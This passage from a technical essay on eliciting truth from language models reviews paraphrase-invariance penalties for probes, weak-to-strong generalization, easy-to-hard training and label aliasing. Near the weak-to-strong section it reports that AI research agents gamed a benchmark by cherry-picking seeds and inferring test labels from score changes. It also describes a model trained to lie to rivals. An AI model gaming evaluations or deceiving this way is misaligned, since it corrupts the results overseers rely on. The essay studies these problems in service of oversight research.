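Let $W_T$ and $W_R$ be the within-cluster variances of truth and of the wording-bound rival. At penalty weight $\beta$, truth's lead is

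$$\beta\,(W_R - W_T) - 0.7$$

where 0.7 is the rival's advantage in variance and consistency. Greater capability helps only if it widens the gap between $W_R$ and $W_T$. In other words, truth must become invariant faster than its rivals, and in absolute terms. If both variances fall by the same percentage the gap narrows, and at a penalty weight of 1 any shared fall of more than about 36% puts the wording-bound direction ahead. Truth also has less room to improve: its within-cluster variance can fall by at most 0.4, while its rival's can fall by 1.5.

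The direction that tracks what people believe scores higher than the truth direction both with the penalty (3.7 to 3.4) and without it (4.1 to 3.8). The truth direction could match its score only if it came to vary less across paraphrases and the popular-belief direction did not. It is hard to see why that would happen, since neither depends much on wording.

A stronger model could also make the penalty unnecessary. Suppose the truth direction had 20% more variance and the same correlation between its "Yes" and "No" scores. Its variance and consistency would then add up to 4.56, which is more than the wording-bound direction's 4.5 even without the penalty. So better VINC-S results on stronger models would support the argument only if the same probe without the penalty improved less.

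### Stability of answers

Most research on paraphrases examines a model's answers, whereas the penalty acts on its activations. Either can be stable when the other isn't. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever its score along a truth direction is above zero. Paraphrases with scores of 1, 2 and 3 all get the same answer, although the variance is 0.67. Scores of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 produce conflicting answers, although the variance is only about 0.01.

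There is fairly good evidence that larger models answer paraphrased questions more consistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that either GPT-4.1-mini or a separate language model flagged as differing in meaning from the original. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this filter 92% to 98% of the time. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

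The table shows the share of questions on which Qwen 3 models' answers to different wordings received conflicting grades. The questions in SimpleQA are about obscure facts, those in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions, and those in GSM8K and MATH-500 are math problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
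|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |
| 1.7 | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |
| 4 | 43% | 47% | 23% | 15% |
| 8 | 36% | 31% | 21% | 9% |
| 14 | 38% | 26% | 17% | 6% |
| 32 | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |

Larger models generally have fewer conflicts, though the largest still has them on 12% to 35% of questions. The exception is SimpleQA, where the smallest model has conflicts on only 8% of questions but answered almost none correctly. Faghih and colleagues graded each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording counts as consistent.

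More knowledge can also bring more conflicts. GPT-4.1 answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had conflicting grades on 30%, while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini answered 16% correctly and had conflicts on 18%, perhaps because conflicts are most common on questions a model half knows. Faghih and colleagues similarly found that the gap between a model's accuracy on the original wording and its accuracy when a correct answer to any one paraphrase counts tends to be widest for models of middling ability.

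This is a problem for the scaling argument, because elicitation matters most for questions near the limit of what a model can work out. As models improve, some of these questions come well within their ability, and harder ones take their place. Stability on a fixed benchmark could therefore keep rising without much change in stability on the questions that supervisors can't answer.

The Qwen models also gave more consistent answers when they reasoned at length first. Some of that consistency comes from text the model writes after reading the question, so it may not appear in the activations that a probe like VINC-S uses, which come from a statement alone.

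In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) found a similar trend in Llama 3.1, with larger models answering more consistently across paraphrases. Choi measured each model's accuracy on three wordings of each general-knowledge question and calculated the standard deviation across the wordings. The average standard deviation was about 0.22 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.11 for the one with 70 billion and 0.10 for the one with 405 billion. However, Choi had selected the questions because the 8-billion model was inconsistent on them, which exaggerates the gap between it and the larger models. On mathematical questions, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters was more consistent than one with 30 billion.

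Choi also trained smaller models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered the mathematical questions more consistently, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Developers can evidently make a model's answers more consistent without making it more knowledgeable.

The relation between accuracy and stability may depend on model size. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) correlated accuracy with the proportion of answers that stayed consistent across paraphrases. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 for larger ones. Each data point was one model on one dataset, so differences between datasets could account for part of either figure. Still, the pattern fits the idea that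 weak models are often stable for reasons other than knowledge, such as a habit of picking the same option, and that stability begins to reflect knowledge in stronger models.

However, the first premise is about credences, which can change while the answer stays the same. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to the options of a multiple-choice question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's probabilities shifted more between paraphrases than those of several other models. But the correlation between its probabilities for different wordings was above 0.7, while the other models' correlations averaged below 0.2. The Qwen model ranked the options in much the same order each time, but its confidence in them varied.

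Not every kind of consistency improves with size. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger Gemma 3 models did worse on a test of whether their probabilities are consistent with implication, although it warns against concluding that they reason worse overall.

Stability across paraphrases predicts correctness much better on some tasks than on others. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested agreement between paraphrases as a sign of correctness in 16 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 on arithmetic word problems to 0.55 on high-school statistics, which is barely better than guessing. On all six benchmarks, repeating the same question several times without rewording it gave a slightly better signal. Wu and colleagues partly blame paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning.

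They got better results when they left the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before it. This signal was generally more informative in larger Llama and Mistral models, which gives some support to the idea that stability becomes more meaningful as capability grows. But they also found that models kept giving the same wrong answer to some questions, particularly in statistics, whatever the context. If a model's activations are equally stable on such questions, a paraphrase penalty can't distinguish the mistake from the truth.

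### Stability of activations

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth directions become more consistent in stronger models. They trained supervised probes on simple affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over |
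|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

This is the most encouraging result for the argument at the level of activations, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so even a probe with 0.51 passes. They also mix two generations of Llama, which differ in much more than size. Llama-3.1-8B does as well as the larger Llama-2-13B. The number of successes rises with size within each generation, but each generation has only two sizes. The best model in the comparison dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

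Negating a statement also differs from paraphrasing it, because negation reverses the truth value. The experiment tests whether one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements. It doesn't measure how much a score varies among wordings of one claim, which is the variation the penalty acts on.

One possible reason for the failures in Llama-2-7B is a feature that tracks whether the words in a statement belong together. "Tokyo" and "Japan" belong together in "Tokyo is in Japan", which is true, and in "Tokyo is not in Japan", which is false. A probe that found this feature would do well on affirmative statements but score false negated statements above true ones. Most paraphrases keep the same names, so the feature would hardly vary within a cluster of paraphrases and the penalty wouldn't remove it. If stronger models represent truth separately from word association, that would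 help probes in general rather than the paraphrase penalty in particular.

Bao and colleagues also compared four kinds of probe and found that the differences between them became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. All four used labels. If the same held for probes without labels, the choice of method would matter less in stronger models, and the penalty would help less.

*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 labelled examples to find individual units inside a model's layers that tend to be most active on the correct answer, then combined their votes to answer new questions. Average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 70% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 78% with the 9-billion-parameter one, and from 66% to 70% between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Some of this improvement presumably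 reflects greater knowledge in the larger models.

Liu and colleagues also found that each question has its own range of activation. The correct answer usually activates a good unit more than the wrong answer to the same question, but no single threshold works for all questions. If rewording a question also shifts this range, the paraphrase penalty can penalize a direction that tracks truth well. Suppose three paraphrases have "Yes" scores of 2, 3 and 4 and "No" scores of 0, 1 and 2. The difference is always 2, so the probe's answer doesn't change. But VINC-S computes the penalty from the two sets of scores separately, and each has a variance of 0.67. The direction is therefore penalized by 1.33, even though the shift cancels out when the probe takes the difference. Using LEACE to erase information about the template removes only the part of these shifts that is the same for every question.

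Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence against the first premise in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. For each altered dataset, they trained a new probe and tested it on statements altered in the same way. A drop in AUROC therefore means that truth has become harder to read from the activations, not just that a direction learned from the original statements no longer fits.

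Probes on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. The AUROC fell as the model assigned the wording lower probability. Haller and colleagues found this drop across all four model families and four datasets, and it remained when they used only questions that the model had answered correctly on the benchmark. Correct answers evidently don't guarantee that a probe can still read the model's activations when the wording changes.

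Haller and colleagues measured the rate of decline as a standardised slope. On the simple statements, it was −0.71 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, −0.43 for the one with 8 billion and −1.53 for the one with 70 billion. They conclude that scale may make the problem worse. Three sizes with no steady trend can't establish that, but they don't support the claim that stability rises with capability either. However, garbled spelling and odd word order are harsher changes than the ordinary paraphrases that VINC-S would use.

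Activations seem more stable under milder changes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and found that a few dimensions captured most of what separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Differences in paraphrase style accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in those dimensions, and a probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on paraphrased answers. Their paraphrases came from simple templates, which probably made the test easy. The result also suggests that when a model's representation of truth is already this stable, making it more stable can add little to its lead over other features.

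At the other extreme, Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a direction that almost completely stopped working on paraphrased questions. Zolfaghari fine-tuned five models, with between 1.4 and 9 billion parameters, on either correct or incorrect answers. A probe could tell the "honest" and "dishonest" versions of each model apart almost perfectly on the original questions. On paraphrased questions its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the rewording changed single words, changed the sentence structure or came from translating the question into another language and back. The probe did no better on the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters than on the one with 2 billion.

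This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the probe separated two versions of a model rather than true statements from false ones. Extra training itself changes a model in ways a probe can detect. When Zolfaghari trained two further versions on data unrelated to honesty, a probe could distinguish them with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more. The original result still shows that a probe can score almost perfectly on one set of wordings and barely generalize to others.

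The choice of wording can decide whether a probe seems to improve with model size. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs. Two directions built from the same pair but with different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions built from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

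Noël then correlated the probe's score with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was +0.94 for one pair of wordings and −0.82 for another. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Extreme correlations are easy to get with only four models, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël split the test items in half. Noël estimates that adding wordings would make comparisons between models much more reliable, while adding test items would hardly help.

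Recognising a test is a different concept from truth, but researchers build many truth directions in the same way. If truth directions behave similarly, two researchers who tested the scaling argument with different sets of paraphrases could reach opposite conclusions about whether invariance helps more in larger models. Noël's results also suggest a reason to train on many wordings that is largely separate from the penalty. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and averaging over paraphrases, as VINC-S does when it computes centroids, should emphasise that common part.

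### Whether rival features stay tied to wording

None of these experiments measures how rival features change with model size, although the argument depends on those features as much as on truth. Some rival features probably stay tied to wording, because a model will always need to track tone, sentence structure and how naturally one phrase follows another.

But many of the features that a probe could mistake for truth concern meaning, such as agreement with popular opinion or the unpleasantness that Schouten and Bloem's probe picked up. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. A stronger model that is better at recognising the same fact in different wordings should also be better at recognising the same opinion or unpleasant event in different wordings.

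The two premises are therefore in tension. As a model's features come to depend more on meaning than on wording, its representation of truth becomes more stable across paraphrases, but there are fewer rival features that the penalty can remove. The penalty would work best in a model that has learned to recognise the same fact across wordings but not yet the same opinion, and there is no obvious reason for models to develop in that order. Rival features that depend on wording are also the easiest to catch without a penalty, because a researcher can reword the test questions and check whether the probe's answers change.

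## Why human labels might carry further in stronger models

If a strong model already represents truth, labels may only have to show which of its features the supervisors mean, rather than teach it what truth is. Suppose a model's activations contain 1,000 equally prominent features. One is truth, and each of the other 999 agrees with any given true-or-false label half the time, by chance. After 10 labels, about one wrong feature will still fit them all. After 20, the chance that any wrong feature does is about 0.1%. If stronger models represent truth more cleanly, they should need fewer labels. These labels could come from easy questions, provided the same feature also represents truth on hard ones.

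However, more labels never rule out ARC's human simulator, which predicts what labellers would say and so agrees even with their wrong labels. A stronger model has a clearer version of the concept that supervisors want it to learn, but it presumably also predicts labellers better. The argument for labels therefore depends on whether training favours that concept or the human simulator, which fits the labels best.

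### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this by using a weak model in place of the human labeller. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to a factor of about ten million. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate its full knowledge of the task.

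Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

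Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varies widely. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on three kinds of task. In the reward-modelling task, the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

| Task | Typical PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
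| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap is small | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, rarely over 20% | roughly flat |

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. The share recovered rose with student size, as the argument for labels predicts. In chess, larger students instead recovered a smaller share of what they could have learned from correct labels. Using a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next, improved the chess results but helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

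The PGR can overstate how much the labels help because it measures improvement from the weak supervisor's accuracy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) instead measures from the strong model's accuracy when it is only prompted. If that prompted accuracy were 80% in the example above, the student's 75% would still give a PGR of 50%, even though the weak labels had made the model worse. This happened in chess, where some strong students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

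Burns and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained linear probes on weak labels, even though a probe only reads a model's activations and fine-tuning changes the whole model. They also found that fine-tuning a model on weak labels, despite their errors, can make correct answers easier for a probe to read. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, and models fine-tuned on correct labels averaged 82%. When the team first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%.

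### The confidence loss

When a student disagrees with a label, ordinary fine-tuning pushes it towards the label. The OpenAI team added a term that pushes it towards its own current answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to $x$ is "true", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's probability rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. Despite the shared name, this confidence loss is very different from the one in CCS, which uses no labels.

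The loss is equivalent to training on a blend of the two targets, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's answer counts as 1. In ordinary fine-tuning the target is 0.3, which moves the student towards "false". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, and the student keeps its answer. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to its full value over the first fifth of training. The labels therefore dominate at first, when their role is to identify a concept, and the student's own answers count for more later.

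With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it didn't help or made results worse. This fits how the loss works, since it preserves the student's mistakes as well as its knowledge, and a student only slightly better than its supervisor has less knowledge to preserve. The loss also needs outside information about the share of examples that are true. The team set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as true, which was right for these balanced datasets but wouldn't be in general.

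The team tried several other ways to help the student. One was a penalty for answering rephrased inputs differently, which brought no improvement on the datasets they tested. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. They had expected it to help because it should make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, and the argument for labels also depends on those concepts being prominent.

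### Which mistakes the student copies

The most encouraging finding for human labels is that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to learn the mistakes. This held on all three kinds of task.

Students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before it had trained on every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR, though finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.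 Some of their success therefore depends on training the student too little for it to learn all of the supervisor's errors.

Their explanation is that one model's errors can be hard for another to predict. They tested this with linear probes on science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the activations available to the student, so the student could imitate it exactly. The student did barely better than this supervisor. In another, the labels were just as inaccurate but the errors were random, and the student did much better than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of an imitable supervisor, the student filtered out those errors but kept the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so it recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy.

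In an even simpler test, the team made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding each one to its prompt, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The confidence loss presumably fails here because the student soon starts predicting the supervisor's label, and the extra term then reinforces those predictions.

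The team describes two ways the experiments differ from human supervision, and calls the first imitation saliency. Pretraining data contains little text by small models making classification errors but a great deal of human writing, so a pretrained language model will probably predict human mistakes very well. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may therefore not hold when people supply the labels, and it could reverse.

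The other disanalogy is pretraining leakage. People can already do the tasks tested, and the training text probably contained similar questions with answers. Knowledge that a superhuman model has learned on its own may be harder to draw out. The team began to study this problem with image models that had learned from pictures without category labels. An old image classifier, AlexNet, supplied labels with 56.6% accuracy. A linear probe trained on these labels reached 64.2% accuracy, while one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%. So weak labels can draw out categories that were never labelled in pretraining, though people can easily recognise these categories.

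Later theory also treats the pattern of a supervisor's errors as central. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes earlier work in which a student improves on its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a supervisor's worth depends on which of its errors the student inherits, so the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. The theoretical model closest to the argument for labels is in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025). In it, the student learns a task's easy features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for the features the supervisor can't capture.

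Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern in experiments. Across 12 pairs of language models, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's, after correcting for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Goel and colleagues also found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If developers replace human labellers with ever better models, these supervisors may make fewer errors, but their students may be more likely to share those that remain.

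Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, explain both sides of the argument by neural networks' tendency to fit simple patterns first. If a model already represents truth, "label the true statements" is a simple rule, and fitting scattered labelling errors would complicate it. But "agree with the user" is a simple rule too, so if labellers tend to reward agreement, the model can learn that instead. Harris and colleagues suggest describing the evaluator's faults in each training prompt, then describing an evaluator without those faults when the model is used. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was trained to check sums with a reward that favoured agreement. The model accepted wrong answers 48% of the time after ordinary training and 22% with their method, though three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour. To use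 the method, developers would need to know how their labels go wrong, which is hardest on the questions they can't check.

### Weak-to-strong results from 2026

More recent methods recover far more of the gap, at least in small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. On a task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on tasks the agents had not used, the best method recovered 94% of the gap for checking mathematics and 47% for checking code.

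One of the agents' methods, which combines weak labels with CCS, has a PGR of 93%. It fits a CCS probe to the student's activations and chooses the sign that agrees more often with the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the label agree, and adjusts it to give consistent answers when the two replies are swapped. The method uses the labels and the consistency requirement to check each other, much as VINC-S does. However, both signals can be wrong in the same way when most of the labels reflect a common human mistake.

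These scores probably overstate the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they could adapt their methods to the test set. Some also cheated, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the best, or by inferring test labels from changes in the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and the results on new tasks are harder to attribute to these problems.

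The attempt most relevant to scaling was the least successful. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The method corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences between replies, which were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences too crudely by asking for a one-word choice. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that human labels carry further in stronger models.

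### From easy questions to hard ones

In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels every question, including those it gets wrong. If supervisors labelled only easy questions and relied on the model to generalize to hard ones, the labels would contain few mistakes for the model to copy.

Hase and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 and other open models on school science, university-level science and mathematics, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They measured hardness in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Then they compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, testing both on hard questions:

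$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{no training}}{\text{hard} - \text{no training}}$$

If a model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly with no training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the benefit of training on hard ones. In the experiments, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%, and it was similar for fine-tuning, linear probes and prompts with about ten worked examples. The effectiveness of so few examples supports the idea that labels point to knowledge the model already has, which is also Hase and colleagues' interpretation.

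Labels on easy questions can even work better than labels on hard ones. They are cheaper, so a fixed budget buys more of them, and people make fewer mistakes on them. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that physicists who have or are pursuing doctorates get up to 40% of some specialised questions wrong.

But although easy labels worked well at every model size, the recovered share stayed about the same between 7 and 70 billion parameters. There were also signs of a decline when the difference in hardness became large, and people could still answer the hard questions.

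The results for chess were less favourable. Each puzzle on Lichess has an Elo rating, which measures how hard people find it. The OpenAI team trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. Training on easy puzzles improved average performance, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the trained models did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Hard puzzles may need a longer search for the right move, and training on easy puzzles can't elicit an ability that the model lacks.

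Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, doubt that easy training generalizes as well as Hase and colleagues found. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest level quickly lost its advantage on questions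 from the middle of the scale upwards. On some datasets, training on a distant level left models worse than no training at all. The pattern was much the same at every model size.

The two papers disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Difficulty for people doesn't reliably match difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. For eliciting knowledge, the most important questions are hard for people to label but within the model's ability. Hase and colleagues come closer to testing that case. The hardest questions in Kordi and colleagues' ranking are ones that most models get wrong, so a failure there may mean that the model had little knowledge to elicit. They also report gains over the untrained model, which don't show how much labels on the hard questions would have achieved.

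The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on easy planning problems. Every method improved performance on harder problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

### When truth and the expected answer always coincide

Easy labels can all be correct and still fail to identify truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

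| Who asks | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The two columns are identical in the ally rows. A probe trained on ally conversations to detect the truth therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, so it could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

In the rival rows each label is the opposite of the other. Whenever the probe scores a rival conversation with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0, it ranks the pair correctly for truth and wrongly for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs therefore always add up to 1:

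$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

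A probe trained on examples where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide doesn't necessarily learn to follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but probes trained on their ally conversations still detected the truth, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97. In a further test on a Llama model, Jayabahu compared two probes that had both classified new ally conversations perfectly. On the same rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. A probe's accuracy on examples where the truth and the prescribed answer agree therefore doesn't predict how it will perform where they differ.

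The game is much easier than the real problem. The prompt contains the secret bit, so the successful probe may just read a stored copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples, which could explain some of its advantage. But the point about the labels doesn't depend on these details. The same tie occurs between ARC's direct translator and human simulator when people label every scene correctly.

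Greater capability can't break this tie, because the labels are the same whichever model they train. It can only change which of the two features training favours. The remedy in the game was to add examples where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, which was possible because Jayabahu had set the bit. Supervisors can similarly add examples of popular misconceptions that experts have corrected, but not of mistakes that the experts share.

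### Probes that carry over to new datasets

Careful labelling can remove some of the unwanted features that coincide with truth. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. A probe trained on ordinary labels can take shortcuts, such as relying on length, since correct answers may tend to be shorter. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word correctly described the answer.

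| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of each combination, half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones have the label 1. So neither the added word nor the length or style of an answer can predict the label alone. The probe has to combine the word with something in the activations that tracks whether the answer is correct.

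Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes only on the TriviaQA dataset and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. The next table compares these probes' AUROCs with those of ordinary probes, which read the end of the answer and have no added word.

| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
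| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, which suggests they had learned shortcuts that work only on that dataset. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

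All the probes in the table are small neural networks. On TriviaQA, the best linear probes had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.10 lower than these. The new labels may put linear probes at a disadvantage, since the meaning of "correct" reverses with the added word. A linear probe can succeed only if the model already represents whether the word fits the answer, whereas a neural network can combine the word with the answer's correctness itself. But if some of the signal isn't linear, a single direction such as the one VINC-S finds would miss it, however good its labels were.

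An AUROC between 0.57 and 0.74 is well short of reliable. Bhandari and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results whether such probes improve with capability. Even with the new labels, the probes could be detecting a feature that tracks whether people would accept an answer.

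## Letting the model label its own examples

Human labels can teach a model what people would accept, so some researchers leave them out and have the model produce its own. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, one that has had no further training as a chatbot. CCS looks for consistency in a model's activations, while ICM uses only the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" after each claim. Developers then put the labeled claims in a prompt as examples or fine-tune the same model on them.

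The idea is that labels reflecting one concept make each other easy to guess. Someone who sees "2+2=4" marked true and "3+3=7" marked false can guess the label of "5+5=10", whereas random labels would not help them.

### The score

Let $D$ be a set of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. To score one label, ICM puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt and reads off the probability of that label. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability:

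$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

It can't exceed zero, and values closer to zero mean that the labels predict each other better.

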